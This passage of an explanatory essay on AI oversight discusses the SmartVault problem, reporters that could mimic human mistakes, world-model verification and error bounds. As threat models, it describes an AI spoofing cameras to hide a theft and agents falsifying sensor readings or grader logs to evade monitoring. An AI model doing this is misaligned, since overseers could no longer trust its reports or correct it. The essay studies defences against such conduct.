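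But the predictor forecast that the camera would still show a diamond after the tampering, so in some sense it represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an addition to the predictor that uses its internal computation to answer questions such as "does the video show what is happening in the room?" If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works.

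The obvious method is to train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly in complicated ones. Christiano and colleagues show how this can fail, because at least two reporters would do equally well in training:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's own picture of the situation into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault.
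- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reading the list of actions, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases people are right, so the translator and the simulator give the same answers. In a complicated case of tampering, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. If people make even one mistake in the training data, the simulator fits the data better because it copies the mistake. The probe that learned what an auditor would find looks like a small, real example of a human simulator.

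Christiano and colleagues structure their research as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a possible predictor, however unlikely, for which it would fail. This standard is as strict as that of the sensor theorem, which also allows no exceptions. Roger and colleagues measure how often a method works on given data, so good scores on their datasets would not be enough to meet the game's standard.

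#### How it differs from an undetectable attack

The SmartVault case is the same as an undetectable attack for a person who has only the video, because the video would look the same whether the diamond was safe or had been stolen and the camera spoofed. More cameras would help only if the AI could not spoof them all. Christiano and colleagues favour many independent sensors but do not want to rely on them, partly because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI.

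The predictor also receives the true sequence of actions, which differs between the two cases. Its input therefore contains the information that a monitor lacks during an undetectable attack on a plant. The open problem is how to extract that information in a form people can trust.

The predictor loses this advantage if a thief swaps the diamond for reasons unconnected with the vault's actions or the earlier footage. It can then at most assign the theft a probability, so it can't detect the attack either.

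The predictor may also represent the tampering without representing the diamond. Once the camera plays a loop, nothing in the room affects the video, so a model that only has to predict the video can do so without representing the room. It might then contain information about whether the camera has been tampered with but not about where the diamond is. Roger and colleagues raise a similar worry about their programs, that a model could predict the result of each test by checking the lines of code that test covers, without determining whether the whole function is correct. Knowing that the camera has been tampered with is enough to reject a plan, but it may not be enough to find out whether a task succeeded.

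### Writing the model down

Researchers could build a model that people can inspect instead of extracting one from a network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

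The world model plays the role of the matrices A and B. It lets a verifier check what an AI's outputs lead to. Without it, the verifier can check only how the outputs relate to the inputs, for example that a program returns a number. Unlike in state estimation, the verifier can examine a plan before anyone carries it out, so an agent cannot pass this check by falsifying later sensor readings.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide:

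| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |

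The SmartVault's predictor is at level 1. Engineers already write good models by hand for systems such as aircraft controllers.

When the claim being checked is "the code works", a counterpart to the plant model largely exists, because the rules of a programming language determine what a program does. A proof that a function adds any two numbers would rule out the version that doubles the first number, however many tests that version passes. It is still difficult to state formally what the user wanted.

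To verify a claim such as "the user was helped", the model would have to include the user. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of a person can be both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and requiring the proof to hold for all of them. The wider the set, the less can be proved. If it includes users who follow any advice in the worst possible way, almost no advice can be proved harmless.

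They also consider a weaker rule, that a chatbot should never give advice it "believes" to be harmful. Checking whether a chatbot follows this rule would require a reliable way to extract its beliefs, which brings back the problem of the reporter.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but calls them challenging to construct. It also lists turning what a network has learned into verified code. Its example suggests that this has a limit, since a physicist could typically write a program for a method of steering rockets but not for how they recognise their own mother. Judging whether a user was helped may be closer to the second task, and so also hard to write as a program.

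*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model from experience and keep refining it, while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyse. The agent would use both to detect and correct departures from its specification. The paper presents this as a vision and supports it with separate results on parts of the problem, such as learning models with a measurable error.

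#### Model error

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model gets less reliable. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least

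(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, the guarantee is about 90 per cent over 100 steps but 37 per cent over 1,000. A 95 per cent guarantee over 1,000 steps would need a per-step error of about one in 20,000.

The formula's result also depends on where developers measure ε. A value measured in ordinary situations may be far too low for the situations an agent seeks out. An optimiser that searches for plans with high model scores will tend to find plans whose scores are too high, as happened with the reward models.

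They also reply that an AI able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside the AI, at level 1, where nobody can audit it. Their most persuasive reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

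#### Channels the model leaves out

Explicit assumptions can still be incomplete. At Natanz, a verifier whose model omitted the data link to the stage pressure controllers could have produced a proof, valid within that model, that the exhaust valves would open in time.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where possible, to err toward including too many possibilities. Where a physical theory holds only under certain conditions, they would have the specification require the system to stay within those conditions. They also want people to be able to audit the model or monitor it while the system runs. But monitoring depends on sensor readings, and an agent that can falsify them can make a wrong model look right, so there must be some sensors the agent can't tamper with.

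Formal proof may help most with keeping the grader's files and the log out of the agent's reach. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that one system can combine strict models of its engineered parts with looser models of people. Proving that no action by the agent can change the files or the log requires a model of a few computers and their connections, which is much easier to write than a model of the user. The proof would not show that the user was helped, but it would put a proven limit on which signals the agent could falsify.
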